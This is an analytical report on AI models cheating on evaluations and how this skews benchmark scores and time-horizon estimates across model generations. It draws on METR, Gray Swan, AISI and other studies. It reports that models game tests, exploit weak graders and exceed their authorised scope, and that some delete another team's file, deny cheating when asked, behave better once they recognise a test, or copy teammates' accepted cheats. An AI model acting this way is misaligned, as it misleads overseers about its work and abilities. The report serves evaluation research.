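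The range is so wide partly because of how the time horizon is measured. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so longer horizons depend on extending the curve beyond most of the data. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve each time tasks become twice as long. If it passes 80% of 16-hour tasks, its odds are 4 to 1 and fall to even at 64 hours. If it passes 95%, its odds are 19 to 1 and fall to even at 304 hours. Regrading a fairly small number of long runs can therefore multiply the time horizon several times over.

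METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those scores may have errors of their own, and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

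### GPT-5.4 and Claude

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, showed a smaller gap. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR put the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours when it counted as success. These figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the article wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work by itself. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4 ranks above Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours, only if cheating counts as success.

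Counting cheating as success therefore multiplied the time horizon by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling every four months. At that rate, the increase for GPT-5.4 equals about 5 months of progress, and the increase for GPT-5.6 Sol equals at least a year and a half.

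The ratio would probably have grown even if both models had cheated equally often, because long horizons are so sensitive to a few marks. Its growth therefore doesn't mean that cheating became ten times more common between the two models. Cheating does seem to have increased somewhat, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR had detected.

But a more capable model doesn't necessarily cheat that much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often than Opus 4.6 on both impossible coding problems and impossible tasks with a graphical interface.

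METR's published trend may also make these problems look smaller than they are. METR's policy is to publish a public model's time horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in, so the trend could leave out models whose scores depend too heavily on how cheating is treated.

### Newer models that cheat less

OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the next-generation GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is also more capable, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

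Independent tests published in December 2026 found low rates of cheating in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, uses its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. It keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

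GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models and from 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The differences between the best models may be due to chance. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can hardly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Since all of these models are recent, it evidently matters a great deal who developed them.

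*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post about scenarios with planted shortcuts, also compares an earlier and a later model. The table shows how the cheating rate changed between them on the same test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, exceeding the authorised scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Gray Swan, 25 scenarios | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
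| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Anthropic, impossible tasks with a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| peralice, one scenario with a planted shortcut | Claude Fable 5.1: 57% | Claude Fable 5.2: 34% |

The rate fell in every row, but it can also rise. Transformer, citing OpenAI's data, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got around restrictions and took unapproved actions far more often than GPT-5.5. Such behaviour in OpenAI's models therefore rose with one release and fell with a later one, while capability rose throughout, which is hard to reconcile with a steady relationship between cheating and capability.

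The fall's effect on benchmark scores is less clear. Gray Swan counts some misconduct that wouldn't raise a score, such as when an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model that rarely takes planted shortcuts may also still exploit graders that are weak by accident. On a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, peralice found that Fable 5.2 exploited flaws in the grader, and judged that the model takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it concerns the kind of cheating that raises published scores.

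Different tests also give different results for the same models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's tests, but across all of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

### Training, prompts and signs of a test

Models from successive generations differ in how often they cheat as well as in ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared closely related models on identical tasks and found that those with more reinforcement learning cheated much more. This kind of training rewards a model for getting results, so it can also reward successful shortcuts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases the rate at which models exploit flawed instructions or tests. The rates were highest in Grok 4 and lowest in Claude models,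 and Gray Swan's results for later models show the same contrast.

Cheating may therefore increase between two generations because of more of this training, or decrease because the developer tried to discourage it, even if capability stays the same. Comparing models that share a base but were trained differently gives better evidence of how training affects cheating than comparing releases gives of how capability affects it.

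The prompt also has a large effect on how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. When the prompt had no warning about cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed tasks by cheating.

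Four models cheated more under that prompt. With 23 tasks per model, chance may explain some of those increases, but Anthropic's tests also found an increase. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 not to cheat raised its cheating rate on impossible tasks with a graphical interface from 24.0% to 31.6%, while the same approach reduced the rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8%. Comparing two models under a single prompt may therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between them.

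How often a model cheats also depends on other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six models in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the shared record was empty, while 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model's cheating rate when it works alone may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a team.

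The most awkward confound is that newer models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognise a test for cheating without being told, the test will underestimate how often the model cheats on an ordinary coding benchmark.

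METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It said that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in a later model could be more worrying, because the model might have learned to evade detection. No evidence shows that evasion explains the low rates in GPT-6 Astra or its successors, but a test that the models might recognise can't rule it out.

### Cheating that evaluators miss

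Suppose two generations of a model both cheat in 10% of runs, and the cheating always earns a pass unless it is detected. If evaluators catch 80% of the first model's cheating and 40% of the second's, the measured cheating rate falls from 8% to 4% even though the actual rate is unchanged. If evaluators count detected cheating as failure, undeserved passes make up 2% of the first model's runs and 6% of the second's.

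Early methods missed some cases of cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) says METR first looked for cheating by o3 in runs with unusually high scores. When its staff then read every run on the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, they found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, so the first search missed fewer false passes than cases of cheating. But on tasks marked only pass or fail, a successful cheat doesn't stand out as an unusually high score, so METR had to use another model to look for it.

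Researchers disagree about how well such judges work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared a language-model judge with human review, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both people and language models potentially unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use software can detect. This works for the planted shortcuts, but a model may still use others that nobody anticipated.

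Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model cheated undetected in the published capability results. It also warns that more capable models may find unforeseen ways to cheat or work harder to hide their cheating. Careful reading lowers the risk of missing cheating, but evaluators can't know how many cases they missed.

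Estimates of cheating can also differ widely between audits. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes when models got no warning prompt, and compares this with two earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful ones. The higher rate may come from newer models, easier access to published solutions or closer reading of the transcripts. To separate a change over time from a change in the audit, one team would have to apply the same method to old and new models.

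### Both errors across generations

No published study appears to have used the same method to measure both false passes and false fails in successive generations of models. Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro comes closest, but it covered models from the same period and had too few runs of each to compare their error rates precisely.

Other studies examined only overstated scores. METR's review of passing patches found only weak evidence that the gap between scores and mergeable work was growing. Kouremetis's comparison of false passes across models found that cheating had inflated one model's results fivefold. That result is based on at most 23 tasks, and the audit didn't look for correct work that had failed.

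Large automated audits mostly count faulty tasks rather than errors in each model's score, so they don't show how those errors affect comparisons between weaker and stronger models. Wang and colleagues inspected 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Their category for faulty evaluation combines tests that reject valid answers with tests that accept wrong ones. Separate counts still wouldn't show the error in each model's score, because the effect of a bad test depends on the work the model submitted.

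Without such data, a fall in cheating could be mistaken for a lack of progress. If an average model stopped cheating on Dreadnode's tasks, its score could fall from 41.5% to as low as 26.1%, depending on how many of the tasks it had cheated on it could solve honestly. A successor could therefore improve by several points and still score lower if it cheated less. And if cheating had been offsetting the effect of over-strict tests, as it may have for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the more honest model's score would be too low.

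New benchmarks make the comparison harder still. Evaluators replace tests that the best models have nearly solved, often with longer and harder tasks on which even strong models fail many runs. Cheating can then raise scores by more than it could on the nearly solved tests, and the new tasks have faults of their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. Where software can't check the work reliably, people or language models have to grade it, and their errors may differ from those of the earlier tests. To tell whether the bias has changed, evaluators would have to run some of the older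 models on the new tasks and audit the passes and failures of both older and newer models.
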